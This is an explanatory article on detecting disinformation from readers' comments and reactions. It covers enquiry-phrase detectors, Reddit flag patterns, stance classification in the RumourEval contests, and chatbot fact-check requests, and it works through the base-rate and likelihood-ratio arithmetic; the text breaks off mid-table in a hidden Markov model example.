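# Using readers' reactions and comments to detect disinformation, and where the method fails for lack of open discussion

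## What it means to read reactions as a warning sign

Reaction-based detection methods look for false stories online by examining how readers respond to them. When a dubious claim appears on a social network or forum, some readers ask whether it is true, while others call it fake, post a correction, get angry, share it or report it. A detector treats these responses as evidence about the claim. In most working systems, it picks out the few items that a human fact-checker should look at first. It seldom settles whether an item is false.

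Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. The European Commission adds economic or political gain as a possible motive and notes that the content may cause public harm. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, compares EU rules, national laws and the policies of very large online platforms. It finds that the dominant definitions include falsity, potential harm and intent. "Misinformation" is used less consistently. The Commission reserves the word for false content shared without harmful intent, whereas *Modeling and Measuring Expressed (Dis)belief in (Mis)information* (Jiang, Metzger and colleagues, 2020) applies it to any false or inaccurate information, whatever the intent. The broader definition suits detection better because a detector almost never has access to the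 poster's reasons.

A rumour is a circulating, checkable claim that some people dispute, and it may well turn out to be true. In *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, a survey of the field, Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2018) define rumours as unverified at the time of posting and object to papers that equate them with falsehoods. A claim's veracity is whether it is true or false, and fact-checkers or other evidence from outside the comments must settle it. An organic reaction is a comment, reply, like, share or report that a real person makes unprompted, without payment or automation. In *Raising the Flag*, a study of Reddit, Achimescu and Chachev (2020) contrast such reactions with the labels that researchers buy from crowd workers.

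Researchers turned to reactions because checking claims and analysing a story's text both have drawbacks. Checking takes trained people and time, and the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* warns that lengthy fact-checking "may come too late". Analysing the text is difficult because people write false news to pass for the real thing, and they may cite true evidence in the wrong context, as Shu, Sliva and colleagues point out in *Fake News Detection on Social Media*. Language models have removed some of the remaining clues. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models produced election misinformation almost indistinguishable from human writing. But readers sometimes know things that the text does not contain, and they comment on topics for which nobody has yet trained a classifier.

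### From replies to a queue

The input is an article and the reactions to it. Shu and colleagues write each reaction as a triple (u, p, t), meaning that user u posted p at time t. E is the set of all such triples for an article, and the task is to learn a function F(E) that returns 1 when the article is fake and 0 otherwise. They also suggest predicting a likelihood instead of a yes or no, because false stories often mix true statements with false ones. A likelihood is also more practical because fact-checkers can use it to decide which articles to check first.

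Turning E into a score takes several steps, and the choices made at each one affect the result. For the first step, collection, Achimescu and Chachev gathered 17 million Reddit comments from the first half of 2020. They took only direct replies to posts and only the first 1,000 under each, assuming that a post nobody had flagged by then would probably stay unflagged.

Researchers then code each reaction, using either a list of phrases or a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. For their classifier, Jiang and colleagues had two trained students read each of 6,809 tweets and mark whether the writer believed or disbelieved the claim. A faculty member settled disagreements. In 45.9% of the tweets, the writer expressed neither belief nor disbelief, so many of the comments people write under a claim don't help in judging it.

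The next step is to combine the codes into one number. A count or a percentage will do, but it gives a careful reader and a habitual complainer the same weight. *Detective*, the algorithm in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017), instead estimates how accurate each user's flags are. Each day it sends a few items to an expert, some of them mainly because the expert's verdict will improve its estimates of the users who flagged them.

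A threshold determines which scores count as a warning. Resnick (2014), whose team at the University of Michigan built a rumour detector for Twitter, set it at three, so a claim becomes a "candidate rumor" when three tweets with similar texts express scepticism. A lower threshold finds more false claims but wastes more of the checkers' time.

*Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster* (Silverman, 2019) described a Facebook pilot in which a model used comments expressing disbelief, among other signals, to flag suspect posts for hired community reviewers. The reviewers searched for sources that supported or contradicted the main claim, and professional fact-checkers could use their findings to decide what to review. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in 2025, describes a similar use of disbelief comments and user reports outside the United States. There, these reactions can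 cause a post to appear lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it, if the system predicts that the post is misinformation.

This last step requires someone to work through the queue. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, the company has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and is testing the replacement in 16 Latin American countries. Under the new system, volunteers write notes on posts, and a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reported that on Instagram the notes covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

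### One post, six replies

Suppose someone posts on a neighbourhood page that the city will cut off all tap water from Friday and that everyone should fill the bath tonight. The post and the six replies below are invented.

| Minutes after post | Reply | Words of doubt? | Stance | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Is this true? I can't find it anywhere. | Yes | Query | Neutral |
| 5 | Filled two baths already, thanks for the warning! | No | Support | Positive |
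| 8 | My cousin works there and it's happening. I'm furious. | No | Support | Negative |
| 11 | This is fake news. | Yes | Deny | Negative |
| 12 | Typical of this useless council. | No | Comment | Negative |
| 50 | Good news, the water company says supplies will run as normal. | No | Deny | Positive |

A search for words of doubt finds two replies. In one, an enquiry post, a reader asks whether the claim is true, and in the other, an informal flag, a reader calls it false in ordinary words. The search misses the reply at fifty minutes, probably the most useful in the thread, because that reply contains no stock phrase. The post would go to a checker if the rule required two such replies, but not if it required three, like Resnick's.

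Stance is a reply's position on the truth of the claim. The thread has two replies that support the claim, two that deny it, one that queries it and one that only comments. The late correction now counts, provided the classifier can detect that normal supplies contradict a shut-off.

Sentiment, the feeling in the text, gives yet another result. Three replies are negative, but one is angry at the council, one at the supposed shut-off and only one at the post. The correction counts as positive. A detector that treated negative feeling as disbelief would get half of these replies wrong.

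An engagement reading is based on who replied, liked, shared or reported, how many did, and when, but not on what they wrote. In this thread, there were five replies in twelve minutes and then a gap. Timing also matters for the other readings. After ten minutes the thread had two supporting replies, one question and no denial, which is a common pattern. Zubiaga and colleagues report that people tend to support rumours early on, whether or not the rumours later prove true.

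### Disputed, false, or meant to deceive

The thread directly shows that some readers dispute the claim. Whether the claim is false depends on the facts about the water company, and whether it is disinformation depends on what the author intended. Work on detection often fails to separate these questions, and a system can be good at finding disputed content but bad at identifying false claims and disinformation.

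Inferring that a claim is false from whether readers dispute it can go wrong in either direction. People often dispute true claims. Jiang and colleagues ran their classifier over a large collection of social media comments and estimated that 12% of comments under true claims expressed disbelief, against 14% under mixed claims and 15% under false ones. People also leave false claims unchallenged, most obviously in groups where everybody already agrees. The words in comments are ambiguous too. Achimescu and Chachev include "bullshit" among their keywords but acknowledge that it may signal displeasure as well as disbelief. They describe what they monitor as "user perceived disinformation", which seems suitably cautious.

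A checker can learn very little about intent from readers' reactions. Suppose the water company confirms that the post was wrong. The author may have misread a notice about pipe repairs in one street, or may have wanted to frighten the neighbours or sell bottled water. The same six replies could follow in every case, because readers respond to the post without seeing the motive behind it. Shu and colleagues define fake news as intentionally false, yet they concede that intention is often "explicitly unavailable" and that most of the research tests only whether the content is authentic. A reader who replies "propaganda" is alleging a motive, usually with no better evidence than anyone else has. A reader who recognises the account from an earlier hoax would have better evidence, but a checker would still have to confirm it.

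People can also share genuine information to cause harm, often by making private material public. The Council of Europe calls this mal-information. Commenters who called such material fake would be mistaken.

### Measuring a detector

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 100 are false. The base rate, the share of false posts before anyone looks at reactions, is therefore 10%. A detector flags 80 posts, 60 of which are false.

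Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag: 60 / 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of all the false items that the detector flagged: 60 / 100, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Recall is harder to measure than precision outside a test collection, because it requires knowing what the detector missed. Zubiaga and colleagues note that only precision could be reported for the first detector of new rumours, which searched for sceptical phrases.

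The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal occurs under false content than under true. In the example the detector flags 60% of the false posts and 20 of the 900 true ones (2.2%), so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 27. It connects to the base rate through Bayes' rule:

odds of falsity after the flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before the flag, the odds that a post is false are 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 27 gives 3 to 1, or the same 75% precision. But if only 10 posts in 1,000 are false, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and a detector with the same ratio has a precision of about 21%, so nearly four flags in five are mistakes. Published scores are therefore hard to apply to a live feed. PHEME, which in 2018 was the only public collection for rumour detection, holds 1,972 rumours and 3,830 non-rumours, so about a third of its items are rumours. An ordinary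 feed probably contains a far smaller share.

Single comments have likelihood ratios too, but the published figures differ enormously. The percentages from Jiang and colleagues give 15 / 12, or 1.25, for a comment expressing disbelief. An older study of 14 Twitter rumours, which Zubiaga and colleagues summarise, found denials in 38% of the tweets about false rumours and 0.4% of those about true ones, a ratio of 95. With a base rate of 10%, one such comment drawn at random would raise the probability of falsity to about 12% with the first ratio and 91% with the second. The two studies counted different things, since nearly all the tweets about true rumours in the older one took a side, whereas most comments in the newer one did not. The older study's sample of 14 rumours is also small. Six doubting replies don't justify applying the ratio six times, because people read and copy each other's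 comments.

### Four conditions

Reactions can serve as a warning sign only if readers can respond, their responses are visible and unfiltered, false content draws different responses from true content, and the responders are real people.

The count of doubts is zero on the many sites and channels where readers cannot comment. It is also zero for a post that everybody read and nobody doubted. Unless the detector has a record of whether readers could comment, a false story on a channel without comments will look as safe as an accurate one.

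Not everyone can see the same comments. Achimescu and Chachev chose Reddit partly because outsiders could collect its content in full, which they could not do on Facebook. Selective deletion does more damage than a lack of comments, because a page owner who deletes every "this is fake" leaves a thread that looks like agreement. In the water example, deleting two replies would remove every denial and leave a question, two supportive comments and a complaint.

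The main empirical question is whether readers react differently to false and true reports. Frequent doubt doesn't help identify false reports if accurate ones attract just as much of it, and 12% against 15% is a small difference. The difference must also appear early enough for a warning to be useful.

Some reactions may come from paid trolls or automated accounts rather than ordinary readers. Shu and colleagues cite evidence that about 1,000 paid Russian trolls spread false stories about Hillary Clinton. People or programs that can spread a story can also praise it in the replies, or call a true story fake. Learning each user's record, as *Detective* does, offers some protection, but a new account has no record. Automated accounts have also become harder to recognise. Xiong and colleagues found some studies that reported more than 98% accuracy in detecting bots under controlled conditions,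 and others in which up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection.

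## Comments that question or reject a claim in plain words

The simplest detectors search for the stock phrases people use when they doubt something. Zhao, Resnick and Mei (2015) described theirs in *Enquiring Minds*. They had noticed that very few of the posts about any given rumour contain a phrase such as "Is this true?" or "Really?", but that many rumours attract a few such posts early on. The detector waits for three similar tweets because people also say "Really?" about ordinary news, such as a friend's holiday plans.

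On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Enquiry posts appeared within 60 seconds. The detector handles a case like this in five steps:

1. It searches the stream of tweets for enquiry phrases and keeps the few that contain one.
2. It groups those tweets by similar wording. People often repeat the tweet they are asking about, so questions about the White House would share most of their words.
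3. It extracts the statement that the tweets in a group have in common, here that explosions have injured the president.
4. It goes back to the full stream for other tweets that make the same statement. This step brings in everyone who passed the news on without questioning it, usually the large majority.
5. It ranks the groups by how likely each one is to concern a disputed factual claim, using features such as the share of tweets with an enquiry phrase. A person then reads from the top.

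On a typical day, about a third of the 50 highest-ranked groups were rumours. In tweets about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, more than half of the top candidates were. According to Resnick, that collection contained 110 distinct rumours, far more than the press covered, and candidates could be detected on average ten minutes after the first tweet about them. He thought journalists could manage about 100 candidates a day, although in an uneventful month most were about celebrities.

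Zhao and colleagues counted disputed claims as rumours whether they were true or false. If half of the rumours were true, the 50 groups would contain about eight false rumours. If there had really been explosions at the White House, people would probably have asked the same question just as quickly.

After the fourth step, a checker has all the tweets about a rumour and can also estimate who saw them. For each rumour, Resnick's team labelled about 200 tweets by hand, trained a classifier to separate tweets that spread the rumour from tweets that corrected it, and compared the follower lists of the accounts that posted each kind. In several cases, the corrections had reached many people, but almost none of them had received the rumour. So doubts that a detector finds easily may never have reached the people who believed the claim.

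### Accusations and their grammar

A reader who writes "This is fake news" expresses stronger doubt than one who asks whether a claim is true. To find these informal flags on Reddit, Achimescu and Chachev first kept every comment that contained a word from any of six groups, such as "misleading", "propaganda" or "fake". That reduced their 17 million comments to about 520,000, or 3%. Many of these weren't flags, because people also discuss fake news as a subject. In a hand-labelled sample, only 27% of the comments with a word from the "fake news" group were flags.

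The second filter checks grammar. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical role of each word, finds the subject, main verb and object of every sentence. The sentence counts as a flag only if the suspicious words have the right role. In "This is fake news", the subject "this" refers to the post and "fake news" describes it, so the sentence matches. The filter drops "Fake news is an overused trope" because "news" is the subject and the sentence is about fake news in general.

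Achimescu and Chachev wrote 21 such patterns. They allow up to five extra words between the fixed ones, so that "These articles sure feel like some sort of disinformation" still matches. "Post is not false" fails because of the negation, but "Not a reliable source" has a pattern of its own. The grammar improved precision for every kind of accusation:

| Accusation | Share of all flags | Precision, keyword only | Precision, keyword and grammar |
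|---|---|---|---|
| Bullshit | 36% | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Misleading, clickbait | 25% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Fake or false news | 23% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Propaganda | 12% | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Disinformation, misinformation | under 3% | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Unreliable | under 1% | 0.15 | 0.67 |

"Bullshit" is the most common accusation and the least reliable, since nearly half of its matches were not flags. "Misleading" is almost always a real complaint, but it is milder and often concerns only the headline.

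The rules had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.45 on 291 newer comments that were not used to write them. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, did somewhat better after training on 573 labelled comments, with 0.78 and 0.54. Achimescu and Chachev kept their rules because anyone can read and change them. The recall figure is too high, though, because they tested only comments that already contained a keyword. A correction in other words, like the late reply about normal water supplies in the invented thread, doesn't count as a miss. The precision figure measures only whether a comment was an accusation, not whether the accusation was right.

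### What one flag is worth

Most flagged posts (82%) had a single flag, while 10% had two and 8% had more. A threshold of three flags, like Resnick's threshold of three sceptical tweets, would discard more than nine-tenths of these posts. Accepting one flag means relying on a single anonymous reader and on software that mistakes an innocent comment for a flag about a quarter of the time. Some of the posts with one recorded flag must have had others that the patterns missed.

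Achimescu and Chachev also compared the flags with a list of untrustworthy news sites from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for credibility and transparency. Reddit users shared 23,076 articles from the listed sites in the first half of 2020, and the software found flags on 830 of them, or 3.6%. It found flags on 2.8% of articles from all other sites, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.29.

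A gap this small is nearly useless to a checker. The study's totals imply a pool of roughly 1.2 million articles, about 1.9% of them from the listed sites. A checker who drew 1,000 articles at random would expect about 19 from listed sites, and one who drew 1,000 flagged articles would expect about 25. A checker who read only flagged articles would also miss more than 96% of the articles from listed sites.

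The comparison is rough because bad sites publish some accurate articles and good sites publish some false ones. This blurs any difference between true and false stories, so readers may tell them apart better than 1.29 suggests. Achimescu and Chachev left checking individual articles to later research. The difference is larger by site, as readers had flagged over half of the listed sites at least once, against 7% of the others, but a site with many articles on Reddit has many chances to attract one flag.

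In most weeks readers flagged fewer than 5% of posts, but at the end of February 2020 they flagged about 16%. The topics that week included the Democratic primaries and violence in Delhi. More false news may have circulated then, or readers may have been quicker to accuse each other.

### Rejections without a stock phrase

A reader who replies "the COVID-19 vaccine does not change DNA" rejects a claim in words that no general list of phrases would contain. In *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter*, Ma, He and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by training a classifier on 1,590 pairs of vaccine tweets and replies that two students had labelled. The classifier used RoBERTa, a language model, to read the tweet and the reply together. A reply counted as countering if it refuted the tweet, questioned it or insulted the person who wrote it. The classifier reached a precision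 of 0.834 and a recall of 0.819.

These scores look much better than those from Reddit, but the two tasks differ. Ma and colleagues counted "you are born to lie" as a countering reply, and they dealt with one subject on which the same few false claims kept returning. A classifier trained on vaccine tweets might do worse on a bank run or an earthquake. What it gains over the phrase list is that it can connect a reply to the particular claim above it. (Sorting replies into support, denial, query and comment takes the same idea further.)

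When Ma and colleagues ran the classifier over nearly two million replies to false vaccine tweets, it marked 35% as countering. They could not calculate a likelihood ratio because they had no replies to true tweets for comparison. That comparison is needed because users dispute true posts too, as *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) notes.

The collection started with 1.52 million tweets that another classifier had marked as misinformation, but only 18% of them had at least one reply and allowed everyone to reply. Among the tweets with a moderate number of replies, about a quarter had none that countered the claim. A detector that depends on readers' objections would have had no input for tweets that drew none.

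Readers were more likely to object to some kinds of tweets than others. Among tweets with similar numbers of replies, Ma and colleagues compared the quarter with the highest share of countering replies with the quarter with the lowest. The heavily countered tweets were ruder and contained twice as many angry words and 29% fewer health-related terms. People whose earlier tweets suggested more education were also less likely to be corrected. Calm falsehoods in medical language are therefore the most likely to go uncorrected, and they may well be more persuasive.

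### Replies that link to a fact-check

Some readers reply with a link to a fact-check, which researchers call "snoping" after the website Snopes. Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs (2023), in *Community Notes vs. Snoping*, collected 52,505 such replies from Twitter between January 2021 and October 2022. The links led to Snopes, PolitiFact or Truth or Fiction. Because people also post these links for other reasons, the researchers kept a reply only if the claim in the fact-check closely resembled the tweet being answered. Human raters judged the tweet and the fact-check at least somewhat related in 81% of the sampled pairs.

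A link to a fact-check is more useful to a checker than a bare accusation, which is only one reader's opinion, because the link provides evidence and a verdict that software can look up. Where several people had posted links under the same tweet, an average of 98% of the links agreed with the majority verdict. But in 23.8% of cases the fact-check confirmed the tweet, so a detector that counted every link as a warning would be wrong almost a quarter of the time for this reason alone.

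Links to fact-checks also come late, because someone has to write the fact-check first. The average delay between tweet and link was 4.9 days, whereas the enquiry detector could find a rumour in minutes. Links took longer to appear under misleading tweets than under accurate ones with similar characteristics. The method is therefore nearly useless against a new hoax. It is much better at catching an old hoax that is circulating again, because a professional has already checked the claim and someone only has to post the link under the new tweet.

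Pilarski and colleagues looked at which tweets attract replies with links to fact-checks. Of these tweets, 56% were themselves replies in someone else's conversation, and only about 27% came from verified accounts. The accounts that posted them had 680,000 followers on average, though a few very large accounts can raise the average that much. Community Notes contributors chose targets with audiences five times as large. Links arrived fastest under tweets about war, politics and business. Only 6% of the tweets received more than one link, so here too the signal usually comes from a single person.

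A person who links to a fact-check may have mixed motives. Pilarski and colleagues cite a finding by Hannak and colleagues that people mostly posted such links to strangers who supported the other American party, partly to display their own allegiance. Links would therefore be scarcest in groups that already agree, however many fact-checks existed.

### Putting the question to a chatbot

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag xAI's chatbot, Grok, in a reply and get a public answer. "@grok is this true?" became the most common message to it, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million fact-check requests in English to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. A later version of the paper gives 1.56 million.

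The enquiry phrase has thus survived almost unchanged since 2015, and it is now easier to use because each request is a reply to a particular post. The detector no longer has to group similar tweets and work out what they are about. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduced a public tracker that lists the posts with the most requests. Mantzarlis regards a large number as a good sign that a post may contain "viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim", whatever Grok replies. The tracker therefore identifies posts worth checking, which may or may not be false. Because it tracks single posts, it also lacks the fourth step of the older system, in which the software gathered copies of the claim that nobody had questioned.

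Researchers now also use language models to classify the comments. In 2020, Achimescu and Chachev removed sarcasm using a short list of signs, such as scare quotes and the "/s" that some users add to a joke. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, instead used Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, to sort 169,137 messages by purpose. They gave it each message together with Grok's answer, an earlier post from the conversation and any images. Only 17.8% of the messages were requests for verification, and another 9.9% were jokes, so a detector that counted every mention of Grok as doubt would mostly count messages with some other purpose. The model's labels matched those of human annotators reasonably well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

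Even a comment that asks "is this true?" can be a taunt. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 by searching for "is this true" and three similar phrases. They then used the language model Claude to classify whether each request was sincere. Because the wording is nearly always the same, Claude had to consider each request together with the post. It classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Other researchers set aside far fewer requests as humour, though they measured it differently, and there is probably no sharp line between a sceptical question and a mocking one.

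Wack and Warren then looked at Grok's answers. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true, so readers were about as likely to ask about an accurate post as an inaccurate one. The share called true varied little by subject, from 49% for religion and identity to 58% for science and climate. Removing the insincere requests raised it slightly, to 53.2%, so the remaining requests were no better a sign that a post was false.

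The 48.6% figure is hard to judge because Wack and Warren did not measure how many comparable posts were false to begin with. If 10% were false, an enquiry has a likelihood ratio of about 8.5 and is a valuable warning, but if 40% were false, the ratio is 1.4, not much better than that of the Reddit flags. Posts that attract questions tend to make surprising claims about public affairs, so a fair comparison would need unqueried posts of the same kind.

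All this also relies on Grok's verdicts. Wack and Warren checked a sample with Perplexity's model, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding cases Perplexity's model could not resolve. Agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence, because they may share sources and mistakes. In the later version of their study that Wack and Warren cite, Renault and colleagues compared Grok with professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok seems to agree with professionals about as often as they agree with each other, though they often disagreed on these posts.

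Grok's answer could serve as a second filter, so that a checker receives only the posts that Grok calls false. This might work for older claims, but it is riskier during breaking news, when an early warning is most valuable. Mantzarlis lists the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran among the events about which Grok confidently spread misinformation, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had raised the problem the year before. A checker who relied on the filter would miss false posts that readers believed and Grok did not call false.

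Bobek and colleagues found that requests for verification came a median of six hours after the post, later than any other kind of message to Grok. This was still about four hours before the first Community Note on posts that received one. The researchers suggest using the requests to direct volunteers to posts that need checking. Volunteers don't seem to follow the requests at present, since posts with more messages to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note once the researchers had allowed for popularity and subject.

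Who asks also affects which posts enter the queue. People who ask Grok are more often Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats, but Renault and colleagues found that both groups were more likely to query posts by Republicans. Most users in Bobek and colleagues' sample had called on Grok only once, so a detector would have little chance to learn whose questions are worth following.

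Grok usually answers within about a minute, and a reader satisfied with the answer has less reason to ask other people. Indicator cites a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes than the projected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. If ordinary replies have also declined, threads will contain more questions to a bot and fewer corrections from readers who know the facts.

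## Whether replies support or deny the claim

A search for words of doubt ignores readers who believe a claim and misses many who reject it in their own words. Stance classification covers both groups because it labels every reply. Most researchers use the four labels that Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*, defined for a public contest:

- Support: the writer backs the claim.
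- Deny: the writer rejects the claim.
- Query: the writer asks for more evidence about it.
- Comment: the writer says something that does little to settle whether it is true.

They illustrate the labels with a Twitter thread from the day of the 2014 shooting in Ottawa:

| Post | Replies to | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Soldiers are back on guard at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier (with a photo) | Support |
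| 2 | 1 | "Apparently a hoax. Best to take Tweet down." | Deny |
| 3 | 1 | "This photo was taken this morning, before the shooting." | Deny |
| 4 | 1 | The writer doesn't believe that soldiers are there now | Deny |
| 5 | 4 | The writer "wondered as well" and has asked someone who would know | Comment |
| 6 | 5 | Thanks | Comment |

The first post has a label too, since people who post a claim usually present it as true. The third is the most useful to a checker because it gives a reason the checker can verify. The fifth fits "query" about as well as "comment", because its writer shares the doubt and has looked for evidence. Annotators often disagree about replies like this one. Their agreement rate was 62% for replies and 81% for opening tweets.

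A single label can also fail to show which part of a claim a reader rejects. In another thread from the contest, a tweet about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café reported two gunmen, up to a dozen hostages and ISIS flags on display. Two replies said the flags were not ISIS flags. Both count as denials, although neither writer questioned the siege.

### Replies to replies

One of the Sydney denials reads, in full, "no she can't cos it's actually not". It answers a reader who asked whether the tweet's author could confirm that the flag belonged to ISIS. Without that question, nobody could tell what the reply denies.

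Words of agreement can mislead in the same way. *RumourEval 2019* (Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reply "absolutely!". It looks like support, but if the post above it denies the rumour, the reply does too.

Zubiaga, Kochkina and colleagues (2016), in *Stance Classification in Rumours as a Sequential Task Exploiting the Tree Structure*, needed rules for such cases because their annotators had marked whether each reply agreed with the opening tweet. The four rules they wrote amount to a multiplication. Let s be +1 if a post supports the rumour and −1 if it denies it. Let r be +1 if a reply agrees with that post and −1 if it disagrees. Then:

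stance of the reply = s × r

A reply that disagrees with a denial has the value (−1) × (−1) = +1, so it supports the rumour. If someone in Ottawa had answered the third post with "Wrong, I'm looking at them now", that reply would count as support despite its tone.

The rules affected only 24 of the 4,519 tweets, because opening tweets rarely deny a rumour. Interpreting a reply in light of its parent post matters more on Reddit, where replies are nested more deeply. Gorrell and colleagues required their Reddit annotators to take a 51-question quiz so that they would not mistake disagreement with the previous post for disagreement with the rumour, or the reverse. Multiplication also works only when the parent post supports or denies the rumour. For a reply to a question, like the one in Sydney, an annotator or a classifier has to work out the stance from both texts.

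### The RumourEval contests

RumourEval ran in 2017 and 2019 as part of SemEval, a series of public tests for language software. It had two tasks, labelling the stance of every post in a thread and predicting whether the rumour was true. The 2017 threads came from Twitter and were mostly about breaking news, such as the Charlie Hebdo shooting. In 2019 the organisers added Reddit discussions and tweets about natural disasters.

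| | 2017 | 2019 (includes the 2017 data) |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour threads | 325 | 446 |
| Posts | 5,568 | 8,574 |
| Support | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Deny | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Query | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Comment | 66.2% | 72.0% |
| Best stance score | 0.784 (accuracy) | 0.619 (macro-F1) |
| Stance score for always giving the commonest label | 0.741 | 0.223 |
| Best veracity score | 0.536 (accuracy) | 0.577 (macro-F1) |
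| Veracity score for always giving the commonest label | 0.571 | 0.224 |

Predicting whether rumours were true was much harder than labelling the stance of replies. In 2017 no team did better than a program that gave every rumour the same answer. The 2019 winner did far better than that, but the runner-up scored 0.286, below the 0.336 of the organisers' baseline system. The test set contained only 81 rumours, so one good result among 13 entries is encouraging but not strong evidence that the problem is nearly solved.

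### Why accuracy hides the missing denials

Accuracy is the share of posts labelled correctly. In the 2017 stance test, 778 of the 1,049 posts were comments, so a program that labelled every post "comment" would be 74% accurate. The winning system, described in *Turing at SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Kochkina, Liakata and Augenstein, 2017), was 78% accurate. It labelled 44 more posts correctly than that program would have.

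That system recognised none of the 71 denials and labelled 68 of them as comments. It recognised 26 of the 94 supporting posts, but all 26 were opening tweets. Among the replies, it identified only comments and about a third of the queries. A detector that relied on its labels would have found no denials of any of the 28 test rumours.

For 2019 the organisers switched to macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On the 2017 test, always answering "comment" gives an F1 of 0.85 for comments and zero for the other three labels. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.21, compared with 0.43 for the winner.

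Denials are rare, so a classifier has few examples to learn from, and they take many forms. The system built by Kochkina and colleagues, for example, mistook the sarcastic "real good evidence. Not!" for a comment and a hostile rhetorical question for a query. Words such as "not" and "never" are of limited help because people use them in every kind of reply. Recognising many denials also requires knowledge of the world. To recognise the third Ottawa post as a denial, a reader has to see that a photo from the morning can't show what happened in the afternoon.

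Later systems found some denials. Zubiaga, Kochkina and colleagues (2017), in *Discourse-Aware Rumour Stance Classification in Social Media Using Sequential Classifiers*, compared several classifiers on eight news events, each time training on seven and testing on the eighth. The best was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps. It read each branch of a thread from the opening tweet to the last reply and reached a macro-F1 of 0.449. A much simpler classifier matched that score once it had information about the surrounding posts, so the context probably mattered more than the type of network. The LSTM recognised 21% of the denials, slightly fewer than the 23% it labelled as support, and it labelled another 44% as comments.

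### Counting the stances

The simplest way to get from stances to a verdict is to count. If S, D, Q and C are the numbers of replies with each label, the share of denials is

d = D / (S + D + Q + C)

and a detector flags the rumour when d exceeds a threshold. In the Ottawa thread, three of the five replies are denials, so d = 0.6. Leaving out queries and comments gives D / (S + D), which measures how the replies that take a side divide. In Ottawa that figure is 1, but it depends on only three people.

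The method seems reasonable because false rumours generally attract more denials than true ones, but counting denials is useful only if the labels are accurate enough. The LSTM's were not, since it correctly labelled 21.2% of real denials and mislabelled 7.6% of comments as denials. At those rates, it would label 7.6% of replies as denials in a thread made up entirely of comments, and 14.4% in a thread split evenly between denials and comments. A real difference of 50 percentage points would shrink to about seven, or between one and two posts in a thread of 20 replies.

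Because comments are so common, most of the LSTM's denial labels would also be wrong. In 100 posts with the same mix of labels as its test data, it would mark about eight as denials, and fewer than two of those would be real. Its total would be close to the true number, about eight, because it would miss about as many real denials as it wrongly marked.

Counting the replies that take each stance did not help much, even when human annotators had labelled the stances. In *Can Rumour Stance Alone Predict Veracity?*, Dungs, Aker and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on 33 features of the tweets and their authors. Adding the percentage of each stance raised the F1 score from 0.553 to 0.557.

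### Using the order of the replies

Dungs and colleagues had much more success when they kept the order of the stances and discarded everything else, including the text. They used hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as the output of a process that moves between a few unobserved states. Each state has its own probabilities for the next label and the next state. The states have no preassigned meanings. Training adjusts the probabilities to make the training sequences as likely as possible.

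One model, λ(true), learns from true rumours, and another, λ(false), learns from false ones. For a new rumour with the stance sequence x, the researchers compute the probability of x under each model:

verdict = whichever of "true" and "false" gives the larger P(x | λ)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each model has two states, "unsettled" and "settled". Every thread starts out unsettled. Before each reply after the first, an unsettled thread has a 50% chance of becoming settled, and it then stays settled. The probabilities of the four labels are:

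| State | Support | Deny | Query | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled, both models | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Settled, true-rumour model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Settled, false-rumour model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose four replies arrive in the order support, query, deny, deny. The thread may have settled before the second, third or fourth reply, or not at all. The probability of the sequence is the sum over these four cases. In each product below, the first number is the probability of that case, and the other four are the probabilities of the replies.

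| Thread settles | False-rumour model | True-rumour model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reply 2 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0050 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 |
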